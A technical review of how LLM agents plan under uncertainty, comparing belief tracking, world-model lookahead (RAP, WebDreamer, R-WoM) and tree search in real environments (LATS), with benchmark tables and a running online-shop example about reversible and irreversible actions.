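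The Belief-State Engine needs someone to supply the complete POMDP model, including how each action changes the state and how likely each observation is. For the Tiger problem, that includes the 85% chance that listening indicates the correct door. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest learning the model from data or getting it from a language model, and they accept that none of their guarantees hold if the POMDP model is wrong. Their program detects only one sign of a wrong model, an observation to which the model gives zero probability. It then logs the event for a person to review and continues from a preset fallback belief.

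*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) studies agents that have wrong assumptions about how their environment works. In one task, a robot arm always ends up a fixed distance from where the program sends it. The usual planners try similar plans again after seeing the arm miss. The paper's agent, InfoSeeker, first asks the language model for a few test actions, such as sending the arm to several points and noting where it lands. The model then summarises the results and writes a plan. This cycle repeats until the task succeeds or 100 steps have passed.

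The table gives success rates on the tasks where something was hidden or misleading. The baseline in each case is the best of four other planners, including ReAct.

| Task | InfoSeeker, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best other planner | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with a constant error | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Robot with reversed controls | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Mixing paint, dirty container | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
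| Mixing paint, wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

The 74-point gain in the abstract comes from the first task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on that task was 10 points. Fang and Ke built these tasks by hand to contain such surprises, so the tasks favour an agent that checks for them. On TravelPlanner, an existing benchmark, InfoSeeker passed 6.11% of tasks, compared with 5.56% for the best alternative.

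Testing actions helped more than warnings in the single-stack task, where InfoSeeker reached 62% and the other planners stayed at 28% or lower even when their prompts described the possible problem. But InfoSeeker doesn't use probabilities, so it can't calculate whether a test is worth the steps it takes. It looks for information in every cycle, which may be why it did worse than simpler planners on the longest stacking task. A search over beliefs would weigh the value of a test against the steps it takes, but it would need a list of possible faults, with probabilities, before it started.

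A language model can supply such numbers, as it does in Tru-POMDP, but it may not use them as probabilities. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, gave models statistics about a nine-room maze, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of cases. In one of their designs, the model writes the map in PDDL, a formal planning language, and a conventional planner finds the route. The model mostly wrote statements with high percentages as plain facts, because PDDL has no way to express "83%". Gemini 3 Flash also contradicted what it already knew 0.79 times per maze with the statistics in its prompt, compared with 0.47 without them. It sometimes reasserted a likely connection that it had already found to be missing, which looks a lot like belief inertia.

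Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test mazes, so the numbers were exact. They didn't test what happens when the numbers are wrong, as a model's guesses about an unfamiliar shop often would be.

### Can a strong model do without?

The same study has the best evidence for plain text. It compares an aggressive strategy, in which the model makes assumptions about whatever it doesn't know and plans all the way to the goal, with a conservative one, in which it plans only as far as the observed facts allow. The conservative agent had only its text history. With Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, it found the coin in all 100 mazes and almost never attempted an impossible move.

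Making assumptions saved model calls when the statistics were available. On the longest routes, the aggressive agent needed 3.9 calls, compared with 6.6 for the conservative one, but it also made 2.9 failed attempts per maze. Without the statistics, the aggressive agent made more failed attempts and saved few calls. The statistics therefore improved efficiency but were not needed for success.

These mazes are a weak test of belief tracking, though, because every observation is reliable, a wrong step does no lasting harm, and a simple program that always walked to the nearest unvisited room also solved all 100. Huang and colleagues also left out the agent closest to a belief planner, one that uses the probabilities only to decide where to look next and waits for an observation before relying on them.

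Noisy evidence is harder to track in text alone because the agent has to combine many weak clues, and exact probabilities helped with this in Tiger. The Tiger and kitchen tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Those newer models might well do the Tiger arithmetic unprompted. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gain with DeepSeek V3.2 than with their small models, which fits the idea that stronger models need less help. But they trained the small models and only prompted DeepSeek, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. None of these studies compares how a current frontier model performs when given its full history with how it performs when given a calculated belief.

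A longer context also doesn't supply missing probabilities, so both kinds of agent have to guess how often the shop uses the "selling fast" badge. If the language model guesses that the badge appears on 40% of jackets in stock and 50% of those sold out, when the true rates are 20% and 60%, a correct Bayesian calculation gives the $55 jacket a 55% chance of being available instead of 33%. The agent would then try the cheaper jacket first. Either kind of agent could find out whether the jacket is available with one click, by opening its page.

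## Can the language model predict what each action will do?

Before an agent opens the $55 jacket's page, a search has to predict what the agent would see there and do next. LLM-MCTS and Tru-POMDP used rules written by people for this, but a customer has no such rules for an online shop. The language model is the obvious substitute, since it was trained on text about many shops and may be able to describe the page that a click would open.

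### RAP

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used one language model both to propose actions and to predict their results. Their method, RAP (reasoning via planning), runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which the model simulates every branch. In most of their tests, the model was LLaMA-33B, which has 33 billion parameters. They used one prompt to get possible actions in the current state and another, containing a state and an action, to get the next state.

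What counts as a state or an action depends on the task. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the state describes where each block is, and an action is a move such as picking up the orange block. In school mathematics, the state contains the values worked out so far, and an action is a sub-question whose answer adds another value.

RAP scores individual steps instead of waiting for a final result. It combines some of four rewards, depending on the task:

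- The likelihood of the action is the log probability that the model gives to it.
- Confidence in the state comes from sampling the predicted next state several times. If seven of ten samples agree, the reward is 0.7.
- For self-evaluation, the program asks the model whether the step is correct and uses the probability that its next word is "Yes".
- A heuristic is a hand-written score for the task. In Blocksworld it grows with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets, and it becomes extremely large when the state meets all of them.

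The search selects branches with UCT. At a leaf, it samples several actions, predicts a next state for each and adds all of them to the tree. At each step of a rollout, the model proposes several actions, and the program takes the one with the highest immediate reward, calculated without the rewards that need many samples. The program then updates the value of each action on the path, using the rewards that followed that action. When the iterations run out, RAP usually returns the path from the single iteration with the highest reward, because Hao and colleagues found that this often worked better than following the actions with the highest values or the most visits.

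### Blocksworld

The table compares RAP with the same model, and with GPT-4, writing a plan step by step without a search.

| Moves in the shortest solution | Problems | LLaMA-33B alone | GPT-4 alone | RAP, 10 iterations | RAP, 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 17% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 57 | 2% | 63% | 86% | 88% |
| 6 | 114 | 0% | 40% | 26% | 42% |

With 20 iterations, RAP solved 64% of the problems overall, compared with about 48% for GPT-4. The lead came from the shorter problems, and the two were almost level on the six-move ones. Having more tries doesn't explain RAP's advantage over LLaMA-33B. When Hao and colleagues sampled ten plans per problem from LLaMA-33B and counted a problem as solved if any plan worked, the model solved 7% of the four-move problems and none of the six-move ones.

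In one example from the RAP paper, LLaMA-33B started by putting the orange block on the red one, which was part of the goal but made the other part impossible. RAP made the same mistake in its first iterations and then found another order. A six-move problem can have up to 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences, so 20 iterations could succeed only if the rewards guided the search in roughly the right direction.

With 10 iterations, a larger model, Llama-2 70B, solved 65% of nearly 600 problems when the examples in its prompt had solutions of the right length, and 51% when they didn't. On the 12-move problems, it solved 32% and 9%, respectively. On a set of school math problems, the gain over simpler methods was small. RAP answered 48.6% correctly, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten ordinary answers. Pooling the answers from all of RAP's iterations raised its score to 51.6%.

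Blocksworld is unusually easy to predict. The puzzles had at most five blocks, all of them in view, and every move had exactly one result. A program worked out the valid moves from the puzzle's rules. LLaMA-33B only had to predict what a move changed, and the program then deleted the conditions that no longer held. The program could also compare the predicted state with the goal, condition by condition. None of this applies to the jacket shop. RAP's tree also has no belief states, because Hao and colleagues treat each problem as an MDP.

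RAP has since served as a baseline in harder environments. *COMAP* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) tested it with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on household, science, shopping and tool-use benchmarks. RAP averaged 18.3%, against 12.3% for ReAct. It gained about 10 points on the household tasks but only one on WebShop, a simulated online shop (from 13.9% to 14.9%). A 4-billion-parameter model is a weak world model, so these low scores don't rule out RAP with a stronger model.

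### Web pages and desktops

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, tested whether language models can predict which page an action leads to. They recorded people carrying out 100 instructions from WebArena, a benchmark that runs on working copies of websites. They then gave a model a page and the correct action and asked which of two pages came next. The wrong option was a similar-looking page from the same run. Four models, including GPT-4o, averaged 54.75% accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

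A year later, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *R-WoM* on 100 new samples and got very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86%. The gap could be due to the different pages or to having the models write out a rationale before answering. Both tests are also easier than tree search, which requires the model to write the right page. That takes much more knowledge than recognising it from two options.

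Mei and colleagues also gave models a task and its first screen and asked for a complete plan. A language model then judged whether each plan agreed with a tutorial for that website or program. Only 50% to 65% did, which they interpreted as a rapid decline from next-state prediction to full procedures. But the two scores are on different scales, since a coin flip gets 50% on the next-state test and a random plan would get close to nothing on the planning test. The clearer result is that 85% to 95% of plans agreed with the tutorial when the models could read it first. So the models could mostly plan but didn't know enough about the particular software. In one example, an agent has to copy a picture from the desktop into a document at the cursor. Without the tutorial, it loses the cursor's position. The tutorial names a menu command that inserts the picture without moving the cursor.

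Small errors in each prediction also add up along a plan. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six steps of a jacket purchase right only 74% of the time. At 86% per step, the figure is 40%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, cites an accuracy of about 99% per step in structured simulators such as ALFWorld, for models trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs. That would give 94% over six steps. Websites are harder because a page contains facts that general knowledge can't supply. A language model can predict that clicking a jacket opens a page with size buttons, but it can't know which sizes have sold out.

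### When other people act too

An online shop can change between an agent's clicks, for example when another customer buys the last jacket. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies environments that other actors can change, using the board game Diplomacy and a betting market. In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and the game then carries them all out at once. Everyone can see the whole board, so only the other players' intentions are hidden.

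OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol predicted the next board without mistakes 40.5% of the time when it received every player's orders, and 7.5% of the time when it received only one player's. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 recorded examples did better, at 65.1% and 20.8%, but its accuracy fell more when the other orders were missing, by about 44 percentage points compared with GPT-6-Sol's 33.

The researchers then tried planning with the models' predictions. A game-playing program chose one country's orders for ten rounds, and the language model predicted the board after each round. They counted a game as a success if the country ended with at least as many supply centres (the cities that players compete for) as it started with. They then replayed the same orders in the real game engine.

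| World model | Other players' orders | Success inside the model | Same orders in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | Hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | Hidden | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Given | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | Given | 55.6% | 50.6% |

The same program playing directly in the engine succeeded 65.0% of the time. With the other players' orders hidden, both models made the plans look about twice as good as they were. Giving the models those orders removed most of the overestimate, so it came mainly from errors in predicting what the opponents would do. Part of the drop from 65.0% to about 40% probably came from replaying a fixed list of orders, which the program could not change when the real board turned out differently. An agent that replans after every observation would lose less.

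Ni and colleagues also found that language models sometimes predict different results for actions that have the same effect. They changed one player's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board, and asked the models to predict both versions. With the other orders hidden, GPT-6-Sol predicted a difference in 40% of these cases and the 8-billion-parameter model in 60%. In a search, such a false difference would favor one action over another. DESPOT avoids this kind of error by testing every action against the same scenarios. A language model that answers a separate prompt for each action may base each prediction on different opponent behavior.

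### Why more search can make the errors worse

Suppose a search compares five plans, each worth exactly 0.5, and the model's score for each plan has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score is correct on average, but the search picks the plan with the highest score, and that score is on average 0.12 too high. The average overestimate rises to 0.22 with 50 equally good plans and to 0.25 with 100, the number of plans in a two-step search with ten actions per page.

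This also changes which plan the agent takes. Suppose there is another plan with a true value of 0.6 and an exact score, perhaps because it goes through pages the agent has already seen. About 58% of the time, at least one of the five worse plans scores above 0.6, and the agent takes a plan worth 0.5 instead. With 50 worse plans, this happens almost every time. The wider search gives the agent a worse result because each extra plan adds another chance of a lucky error.

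Another experiment found the same effect in Diplomacy. At each turn, the agent drew up to 32 candidate sets of orders and chose the one that a trained world model rated highest. When the other players' orders were hidden from the model, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates, but the real gain did not. When the model received those orders, more candidates did help, and with ten the agent did nearly as well as when it used the real game engine to choose.

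Averaging reduces random errors. Scoring each of the five plans 25 times would cut the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02 and the winner's overestimate from 0.12 to about 0.02. MCTS gets some of this benefit because it visits promising branches repeatedly and keeps their average. RAP loses part of it when it returns the path from its single best iteration. In Blocksworld that does little harm, since a state that meets every goal condition is a solution unless the model has mispredicted a move. On a website, where the reward is the model's score for a page it predicted, the best single iteration may be the one with the largest error.

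An error that recurs in every simulation doesn't average out. If the world model overrates one branch by 0.1 each time, UCT runs more and more simulations of that branch, and they all repeat the mistake. Correcting it requires information from outside the model, such as a tutorial, a test against recorded data or the real next page.

### Looking one step ahead

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a system that uses GPT-4o to predict how actions would change a web page. GPT-4o proposes several actions, drops those that seem irrelevant, and writes a short description of what each remaining action would change. In response to a second prompt, it rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the ratings over several simulations. WebDreamer does not build a tree below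 the first action. It carries out the action with the highest average on the real website, then repeats the process from the page that appears.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No lookahead | WebDreamer | Search with real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | not run |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | not run |

VisualWebArena runs on private copies of three websites, so a search there can try real clicks and reset the site afterwards. The other two benchmarks use live websites. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, WebDreamer took about three minutes per task, compared with a minute and a half without lookahead and 13 minutes for search with real clicks.

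On the shopping tasks, most of WebDreamer's gain came from its predictions rather than from having GPT-4o reconsider its options. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than with no lookahead. Chae and colleagues measured how much perfect predictions would help. Given a page and ten possible actions, GPT-4o chose the right action 53% of the time. When it could also see the page that each action actually led to, it was right 73% of the time.

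Chae and colleagues trained a world model to predict how an action changes a web page, instead of predicting the whole new page. A simplified text version of a page averages about 4,000 tokens, and a click usually changes only a small part of it. Their program compares the pages before and after an action and lists the elements that the action added, removed or updated. A language model turns the list into a short description, which the world model learns to predict. Their agent, WMA, uses the world model to look one step ahead. It cost 6.8 times less to run and was 5.3 times faster than an agent that searched with real clicks.

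WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps, it lost part of its advantage over the agent without lookahead. For the second step, GPT-4o has to choose an action on a page it has only predicted, and it tends to choose whatever would finish the task, even if the predicted page doesn't offer it. In the shop, it might click a button for size M that its description of the page doesn't include. Every first click then seems to lead to a blue jacket in the basket, so the scores no longer separate good first clicks from bad ones. The short descriptions probably contribute too, because they leave out everything that stayed the same and give GPT-4o little information for the second prediction.

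Tutorials let the agent look somewhat further ahead. R-WoM, which Mei and colleagues built after their tests, finds tutorials for the task and puts them in the world model's prompt. It also ranks the imagined futures against each other, because several plausible ones often get the same absolute score. WebDreamer's success declined beyond two steps in their tests, while R-WoM's peaked at about three. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 87 desktop tasks, R-WoM succeeded 38.5% of the time, WebDreamer 31.2% and the agent without lookahead 28.5%. Giving that agent the tutorials alone didn't help (27.8%). The differences were smaller on 113 website tasks, where R-WoM succeeded 34.6% of the time and the agent with tutorials alone 32.8%. Mei and colleagues chose tasks for which tutorials existed, which favours their method.

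They also tested desktop tasks that had no ready-made tutorials, so they generated about 1,300 tutorials from recordings of other tasks. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent succeeded 45.8% of the time without lookahead, 46.4% with WebDreamer's unaided lookahead and 49.3% with R-WoM. Liu and colleagues found somewhat larger gains with newer models and a simpler method, in which the model imagines the result of one action and then makes its final choice. Averaged over their benchmarks, GPT-5.4 improved from 67.8% to 70.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 70.8% to 74.1%. They didn't test whether having the model reconsider the action without a prediction would have helped as much.

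One-step lookahead can also undervalue a click that gathers information. Suppose the world model correctly shows the $55 jacket sold out in size M in two thirds of its simulations. If the scoring prompt rates those pages as incorrect (0) and the others as on track (0.5), opening the jacket's page averages 0.17, while any harmless click that always looks on track gets 0.5. Opening the page is still a good move, because the agent can go back and buy the $75 jacket if the cheaper one is sold out. POMCP would account for this option because its tree continues past the observation, whereas WebDreamer would need a scorer that accounted for it.

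### World models written as code

A language model can also write a program that predicts the next state. The program always gives the same output for the same input, and a search can run it thousands of times without calling the model again. People can test it against recorded data before an agent relies on it.

In PIANIST, a language model turns a written description of a game into code for its rules. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error and repairs it. At six-card Goofspiel, PIANIST's planner did about as well as one that used the true rules. In 300 games with 12 cards, PIANIST won 47.3% and its opponent won 47.0%. The opponent evaluated positions with random rollouts, while PIANIST used a scoring rule that the language model had written, so the even result doesn't prove that the generated rules were perfect.

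The second game was Taboo, in which one player gives clues to a secret word without using certain forbidden words. The partner guessed the word at the first attempt in 9 of 15 games with PIANIST's clues, in 8 with clues that the language model chose directly and in 13 with clues from people. The rules of Taboo are easy to write as code, but the hard part is predicting what the partner will guess, which the rules don't cover.

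In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from recordings of play instead of written rules. They gave a language model the moments in which something unusual happened, such as a collision, along with a short file about the game's objects and layout. The model then wrote a Python program that simulates the game. They generated several programs and kept the one that best predicted held-out recordings. To test this program, they started it and the real Atari emulator from the same position and held one action for 8 or 16 frames in both. A prediction counted as correct only if the player ended on the same pixel.

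In the maze game Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio correctly predicted the result of the agent's chosen action 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small programs. But with Qwen3-Coder as the planner, the agent reached five of eight subgoals whether the predictions came from Mind-Studio, PoE-World, a language model predicting in text, or the real emulator. Qwen3-Coder was apparently what held the agent back. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the planner, the agent reached all eight subgoals using the emulator's exact previews, but still only five using any of the three learned models.

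Dong and colleagues compared 56 pairs of learned world models that differed in accuracy, across four games and five planners. The more accurate model led to a better game result in 16 pairs, the same result in 28 and a worse result in 12. A search also depends most on how well the model predicts the alternatives to the chosen action, which accuracy on the chosen action doesn't measure. Across all possible actions in Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio was right 25% of the time and the text predictor 31%. Much of the text predictor's score came from predicting that a player who does nothing stays put, and none of its predictions for moving left or right were exactly correct.

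Mind-Studio's programs are deterministic, so they can't represent enemies that move or reappear at random. Even a perfect program would solve only part of the problem. In Diplomacy, the game's engine applies the rules exactly, and Ni and colleagues used it to compute the next board from the orders that GPT-6-Sol predicted for the other players. The whole board was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 11.9% when GPT-6-Sol also worked out the result itself. For their trained 8-billion-parameter model, the engine raised the figure only from 22.9% to 23.4%. Nearly all of the remaining error came from the predicted orders. A program for the jacket shop could likewise handle the basket and the size buttons perfectly but be unable to predict whether the jacket is in stock.

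## What changes when the search acts in the real environment?

One click on the $55 jacket's page would show whether it is in stock in size M. Instead of predicting the result, a search can carry out each candidate action, read what happens, and go back to try another. Language agent tree search (LATS), by Zhou and colleagues, works this way. This avoids prediction errors, but only if the program can restore the environment to its earlier state.

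### How LATS works

Each round starts with ordinary UCT selection, which leads the program to a node without children. In the shop, that node might be the first page of results for "blue rain jacket".

To expand a node, the program samples five actions from the language model, such as opening either jacket or adding a size filter. It carries out each action on the website from that same page and stores each resulting page as a new node.

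The program then gives each new node a value:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the score from 1 to 10 that the language model gives after reading the instruction and everything that has happened on this path, and reasoning about it. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which is higher for actions that the model proposed several times, because repeated proposals tend to be better. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.8 for shopping and programming and 0.5 for question answering. If, on a scale from 0 to 1, the page of the $75 jacket gets 0.7 from the model and 0.6 for self-consistency, its value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68. In RAP, the model rates a state it predicted itself, whereas in LATS the model has already seen the real page.

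In simulation, the program continues from the best-scoring child. At each step it again samples five actions, carries them out and scores them, until the run ends in a purchase or reaches the step limit. If the purchase meets every requirement, the whole search stops. Otherwise, backpropagation averages the result into the value of every node on the path. The model's score counts as much as one real result, so if the run ends with a jacket that earns a reward of 0.5, the page's value drops from 0.68 to 0.59.

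LATS adds a last step, reflection. After a failed run, the model writes a few sentences on what went wrong and what to do instead. In the prompt's worked example, an agent bought a $100 pack of crisps on a $30 budget and resolved to check prices next time. Later prompts for choosing actions and for scoring pages include the failed run and the reflection.

### What the 2023 tests measured

The table shows the share of tasks solved with GPT-3.5. Answering a HotPotQA question requires facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and the agent can search Wikipedia. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems.

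| Test | Tasks | ReAct | Best of many ReAct runs | Reflexion | RAP | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 100 | 32% | 38% | 51% | 54% | 63% |
| WebShop | 50 | 28% | 32% | 35% | not run | 38% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 56.9% | not run | 68.1% | 63.1% | 83.8% |
| MBPP | 397 | 67.0% | not run | 70.0% | 71.4% | 81.1% |

(The RAP figure for HotPotQA is for a version that also acts in the environment.)

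On HotPotQA, the environment reported whether an answer was right as soon as an agent gave it. Zhou and colleagues gave this signal to every method, which keeps the comparison fair. But LATS could make up to 50 attempts and stopped at the first correct one, so its score of 63% is the share of questions it answered correctly at least once. An agent answering a real question gets no such signal and would have to decide which of its answers to trust.

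Repeated guessing doesn't explain the result, though. The best of 50 plain ReAct runs was right 38% of the time, and the best of 250 only 42%. The lead over RAP is less certain, since a difference of nine questions out of 100 could be due to chance.

Access to Wikipedia also contributed surprisingly little. A version of LATS that reasoned without looking anything up scored 62%. The best result, 71%, came from reasoning first and switching to Wikipedia after a failure, but an agent can only make that switch if it receives feedback that it has failed.

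On WebShop, LATS succeeded only slightly more often than ReAct. It bought exactly the right product in 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 16 for the best of 30 ReAct runs. Reflexion's success rate of 35% is not a whole number of tasks out of 50, so it must come from another sample or from several runs. LATS did clearly better than ReAct on the average score, which gives partial credit for each requested feature the product has. It scored 75.9, compared with 59.1 for the best of 30 ReAct runs and 82.1 for human experts. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for WebShop had a lower average score than LATS, at 67.5, but bought exactly the right product more often, 45% of the time.

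The programming tests are the most convincing because LATS had no access to the correct answers during the search. GPT-3.5 wrote its own unit tests, the search used the share of them that a program passed as its reward, and only the final program was run on the real tests. These tasks are also the easiest kind of environment to search, because each action is a complete program, so there is no sequence of steps to plan, and running a wrong program does no harm. With GPT-4, the lead over Reflexion on HumanEval shrank to about three problems (92.7% against 91.0%).

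### Which parts matter

Zhou and colleagues removed or changed one part of LATS at a time on the 100 HotPotQA questions, where the full method scored 63%.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Without the language model's scores | 37% |
| Depth-first search instead of MCTS | 42% |
| One sampled action per step instead of five | 48% |
| Exploration weight of 0.5 instead of 1 | 55% |
| Without reflection | 58% |

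The model's scores matter most. Without them, the tree search did no better than repeated ReAct runs, because its only remaining guidance was the right-or-wrong signal at the end of each attempt. The full method answered five more questions correctly than the version without reflection, a difference that could be due to chance. On WebShop, the reflections were often too generic to be useful.

On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, LATS solved 22 of 50 games with self-consistency and 20 without it, so there is little evidence that self-consistency helps.

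The comparison with Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that searches over written reasoning steps, is hard to interpret because the paper gives two scores for what appears to be the same set-up. Tree of Thoughts with actions added scores 39% in some tables and 49% in others. The depth-first version of LATS did better than Tree of Thoughts if the lower figure is correct, but worse if the higher one is.

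### A retest under equal limits

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) reported much less favourable results for LATS in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. They ran it on the household simulator ALFWorld, on ScienceWorld, and on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that require web searches, files and code. Every method had the same limit on interaction steps, which for LATS included the steps spent on branches it later abandoned. The figures are average success rates over the three benchmarks.

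| Language model | ReAct | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In the retest, LATS did worse than ReAct in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The step limits probably explain much of this. LATS could try three actions per step and look five steps ahead, so one full round took about 15 actions, and GAIA allowed only 24. In 2023, LATS had 50 attempts per question. The agents in the retest also couldn't find out whether a GAIA answer was right, and LATS trailed ReAct on GAIA with all three models.

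Yu and colleagues were testing a competing method and chose the LATS settings themselves, so a better-tuned version might have done somewhat better. But the retest shows that the 2023 gains depended on allowing many attempts.

### Putting the environment back

Zhou and colleagues built LATS on the observation that an agent can return to an earlier step by "simply copy-pasting historical text input". This restores the prompt, but not the state of a server the agent has changed.

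Suppose the agent puts the $55 jacket in the basket, and the search then returns to the results page to try the $75 one. If the program only restores the earlier prompt text, the prompt describes an empty basket while the first jacket is still in the basket on the shop's server. The agent adds the second jacket, checks out, and buys both. Once the text is restored, the history stored in the node no longer matches the state that produces the next page.

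The 2023 tests barely covered this problem. Wikipedia searches change nothing, and every program starts afresh. Buying a product in WebShop does have consequences, but it ends the episode, and the next attempt starts a new one. An agent could therefore buy the wrong product in 29 attempts, buy the right one in the 30th, and count as successful, whereas in a real shop the user would have to pay for all 30 orders.

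LATS assumes that the agent can return to earlier states. Zhou and colleagues name this as one of the method's two main limitations, alongside computational cost, and accept that not every environment allows it. In their appendix they defend the assumption as "not a shortcoming but rather a feature", arguing that it holds for programming, WebShop, ALFWorld and ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use. The first three are simulators or isolated code runs, which researchers can reset at will. ToolBench is a doubtful example because it covers thousands of real-world APIs, and a call to one can change something on another company's computer.

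*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes restoring an agent's context from restoring its environment. The context is only data, so a program can always cut it back to an earlier point. Whether the environment can be restored depends on the action. Reading a page changes nothing, so it needs no undoing. Some actions have an exact inverse, as removing a jacket from the basket reverses adding it. The agent can only compensate for others, such as by returning a delivered jacket for a refund, which leaves the user roughly but not exactly where they started. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists actions that cannot be undone at all, including sending an email, making a financial trade and giving a patient medication, and describes the reliance on undoing as a significant limitation of current search methods in general.

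Engineers have largely solved the problem for agents that work inside a sandbox, an isolated computer that the researchers control. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a system that saves and restores a sandbox's files and running processes within milliseconds. *Planarian* (2026) describes a similar system that can also split a saved sandbox into several copies. Its developers used it to extend an MCTS-style search for software engineering to command-line tasks. The search had relied on the version-control program Git, which can restore old versions of files but not a database server that a command has shut down.

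A snapshot covers only what is inside the agent's sandbox, which excludes the jacket shop's server. In their GAIA tests, Yu and colleagues deleted files that an abandoned branch had created and restored files it had changed, but they point out that no checkpoint can retract an email the agent has already sent.

### When luck decides what an action does

In the published pseudocode for LATS, the program carries out each sampled action once, stores the observation, and reuses it whenever the search passes through that node again. If clicking "Add to basket" works half the time, the tree therefore records the click as either always working or always failing, depending on the first try.

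*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) describes the standard MCTS design, in which the tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the program samples a new outcome on every visit. With enough samples, the averages approach the true odds. After n tries of an action that works half the time, the observed success rate is typically off by about 0.5/√n, so getting within about 0.1 takes 25 tries of that one action, whereas LATS had 30 attempts for an entire WebShop task.

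*PlanU* (Deng, Deng et al., 2025) uses two stocks to illustrate how search can choose badly when outcomes are random. Stock A always earns 0.9. Stock B earns 1 with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.6 on average. RAP samples the outcome of buying B several times from its world model and keeps the most frequent result, so it values B at 1 and buys it every time. A LATS-style search that tries each stock once would prefer B 60% of the time. If it then invested for real, it would earn 0.72 on average, compared with 0.9 for always buying A.

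Duplicate actions make the problem worse. The pseudocode adds each of the five sampled actions to the tree as a separate node, so if the model proposes B three times, B has three chances to yield a reward. At least one of the three does so about 94% of the time, and the search follows the node with the best value.

In a benchmark, this kind of luck can count as skill. LATS can go back and retry until an attempt succeeds, and that success ends the task, so it never has to repeat the plan. A plan that works 10% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries, but an agent that can try it only once has just a 10% chance.

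Deng and colleagues' method, PlanU, keeps several possible results under each action and queries the environment again on each visit. They tested it with a small model, Mistral-7B, on a version of Blocksworld where each move has a 20% chance of failing and leaving the blocks where they were.

| Moves in the shortest solution | Tasks | RAP | LATS | PlanU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 89% | 95% | 100% |
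| 4 | 76 | 51% | 68% | 80% |
| 6 | 145 | 17% | 35% | 56% |
| 8 | 143 | 0% | 8% | 22% |

LATS did better than RAP, which Deng and colleagues attribute to LATS's reflections, and PlanU did better than both. They also ran ten WebShop tasks in which a click failed if the simulated network took longer than ten seconds. PlanU completed five and LATS completed three, but ten tasks are too few to show which method is better.

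It is unclear how much of PlanU's lead comes from sampling outcomes repeatedly. PlanU also gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and stores a distribution of returns for each action, although by default it uses only the average to choose. Blocksworld is also a mild test, because a failed move only wastes a step. A payment that goes through without showing a confirmation page would be much worse, since an agent that assumes the payment failed will pay again.

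### What an undone branch gives away

The agent also keeps what it learned when it goes back. In the two-door problem, the best plan without a way back is to look and then open the door with the prize, for a total of 9. A search that can undo its actions opens the left door, gets −10, goes back, and opens the right door. The path it returns contains only that last action, with a reward of 10. Looking first would only lower this total by a point, because the search has already found the prize by trying the doors and the returned path leaves out the −10.

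Determinization also undervalues looking, but it only assumes that the agent knows where the prize is. With undo, the agent actually finds out where the prize is, so it gets the 10 as long as opening the wrong door can really be undone. If the wrong door's −10 still counted, opening doors until the prize turned up would average 5, and looking first would be better again.

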